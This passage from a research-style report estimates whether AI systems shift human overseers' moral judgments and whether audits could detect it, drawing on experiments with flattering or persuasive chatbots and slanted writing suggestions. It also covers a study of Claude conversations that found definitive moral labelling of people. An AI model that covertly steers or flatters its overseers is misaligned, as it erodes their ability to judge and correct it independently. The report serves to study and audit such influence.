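Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that participants' views shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale in the later experiments, or about 0.75 points on a seven-point one. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that about 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words. The views of people who used no suggestions also shifted, so reading them seems to be enough. The suggestions had more effect than the same arguments in a fixed text.

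Suggestions can also influence the reasons people give. In 1,290 writing sessions analysed in *Reactive Writers* (2026), an assistant critical of social media often suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and these topics became more common in the finished essays. An auditor who collects overseers' reasons for their verdicts should therefore have them write without an AI assistant.

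### Which shifts an auditor could detect

These effects are on different scales, so each needs its own threshold. The comparison assumes that the AI system shifts judgments of every repeat case by the same amount in the same direction. The rating figures use the seven-point scale, and the ranges for Teng and colleagues allow for regression with correlations of 0.66 and 0.9.

| Influence | Shift | Needed for one overseer | Needed for a team of 20 | Detectable in |
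|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery about an imagined dispute (Cheng and colleagues) | 2.04 points | 1.0 | 0.23 | One overseer |
| Flattery about a real dispute (Cheng and colleagues) | 1.04 points | 1.0 | 0.23 | One overseer, barely |
| Push towards strictness (Teng and colleagues) | 0.94 points, or 0.20–0.72 after regression | 1.0 | 0.23 | A team, probably |
| Push towards leniency (Teng and colleagues) | 0.38 points, or 0.01–0.27 after regression | 1.0 | 0.23 | A team or neither |
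| Slanted writing suggestions (Science News Explores) | about 0.75 points | 1.0 | 0.23 | A team |
| Arguments from one moral theory, after two weeks (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.60–0.68 on the relative scores | 2.6 | 0.58 | A team |
| Advice on diverting the trolley (Ikeda) | about 15% of verdicts | 27% | 6% | A team |

More sessions would lower the thresholds for one overseer. With four sessions a month and 50 cases spread across them, an audit could detect a shift as small as about 0.75 points, roughly the size of the effect from writing suggestions. Her answer to a single case still wouldn't reliably reveal any of these shifts, because one rating has to change by at least 4 points to count.

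### Whether the influence spreads to other cases

In most of these experiments, people judged the same case or issue that the AI system had just addressed, but an overseer's repeat cases may be about something else. If the system's arguments shift her ratings by 0.94 points on only five of the 50 repeat cases, her average rating moves by 0.09 points, which is too little to detect reliably even in a team of 20.

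The evidence on whether influence spreads is mixed. Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues also rated how much punishment each person deserved. When the chatbot argued for leniency about an act, punishment ratings for the same act didn't change detectably. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 4.25 by the follow-up, but this analysis included only 26 people.

After the dilemmas in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 people about 11 public policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed. By making people more concerned with rules, the rule-based chatbot appeared to lower agreement with ten of them by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

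These figures are statistical estimates of how much influence passed through the rules score, and they assume nothing else links that score to people's views on policy. Directly comparing average support between the groups would give stronger evidence. Still, shifts of this size across many unrelated cases would be large enough to detect in a team.

If influence doesn't spread to other subjects, an auditor can still detect it by testing the affected subjects separately. Suppose she knows from the system's past answers that it often defends frankness about medication, and five of the 50 repeat cases concern this. By the earlier formulas, an audit of a team of 20 would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.49 points on those five cases. A shift of 0.94 points on them would be easy to detect, though it was too small to detect in the average over all 50.

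### Influence in ordinary conversations

Talking with a chatbot instructed to change someone's mind is a poor model of an overseer's normal work. She reads answers written for other people, and her job is to find fault with them. The system may also push her judgments in different directions on different subjects.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. One sign was "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgments over to the AI system. For example, Claude told some users definitively that a person in their life was "toxic" or "narcissistic", without prompting them to work out what they themselves valued.

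The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe potential for distorted value judgments must have been rarer. Milder forms were more common. Moderate or severe potential for harmful influence seemed to become more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of users who leave ratings may have changed.

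These rates can't be converted into scale points. Sharma and colleagues measured mainly whether a conversation *could* distort someone's judgment, since transcripts rarely show what people valued beforehand or what they did afterwards. They call a value judgment distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values, whereas drift includes lasting changes that the overseer would endorse on reflection. An overseer can also drift without asking an AI system for a moral verdict.

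One experiment comes closer to testing what happens when people learn a system's outlook without being argued with. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people predicted how a language model would judge morally contested situations. Half predicted the judgments of a model trained only on texts published before 1930, and the other half those of a modern model. Afterwards, the first group was less inclined than the second to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. However, the participants had also chatted with the model, and the result concerns their beliefs about history. The experiment did not measure whether their own moral verdicts moved towards the model's.

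### From one conversation to months of work

None of these experiments followed working overseers, and none lasted longer than three weeks. Teng and colleagues call for studies over months or years. Markiewicz and colleagues did follow annotators through two weeks of work, but without a comparison group. Any estimate for a three-month audit is therefore guesswork, though Lyu and colleagues' results give some idea of what it would depend on.

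After two weeks, about 72% of the shift in the rules score remained (0.60 / 0.83). If it kept fading at that rate, about 12% would remain after three months, or 0.10 on the relative score. An audit in June could then not detect the shift caused by a single persuasive session in March, even in a team of 20.

Regular exposure could have a larger effect, because each week adds to what remains from earlier weeks. At the same rate of fading, 85% of a shift lasts from one week to the next. If each week of work added a push of *a*, the total after 13 weeks would be

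*a × (1 − 0.85¹³) / (1 − 0.85) = 5.9 × a*.

If AI pushed overseers' judgments by 0.1 a week, an eighth of the effect of the experimental session, the total shift would be 0.59. An audit of a team of 20 would have about an 80% chance of detecting it, but a single overseer's result would look like ordinary fluctuation. With a weekly push of 0.03, the total shift would be 0.18, and even the team's result would usually be within the range expected by chance.

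The real effect could be smaller if overseers stop responding to arguments they have read many times. It could be larger if they repeat the system's arguments to each other, or if each argument makes them more receptive to the next.

A developer could measure the effect of the work directly when it hires new overseers. It could randomly choose who starts in March and who starts in June, give both groups the same repeat cases in both months, and use the later starters as the comparison group. It would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 on the relative scores.
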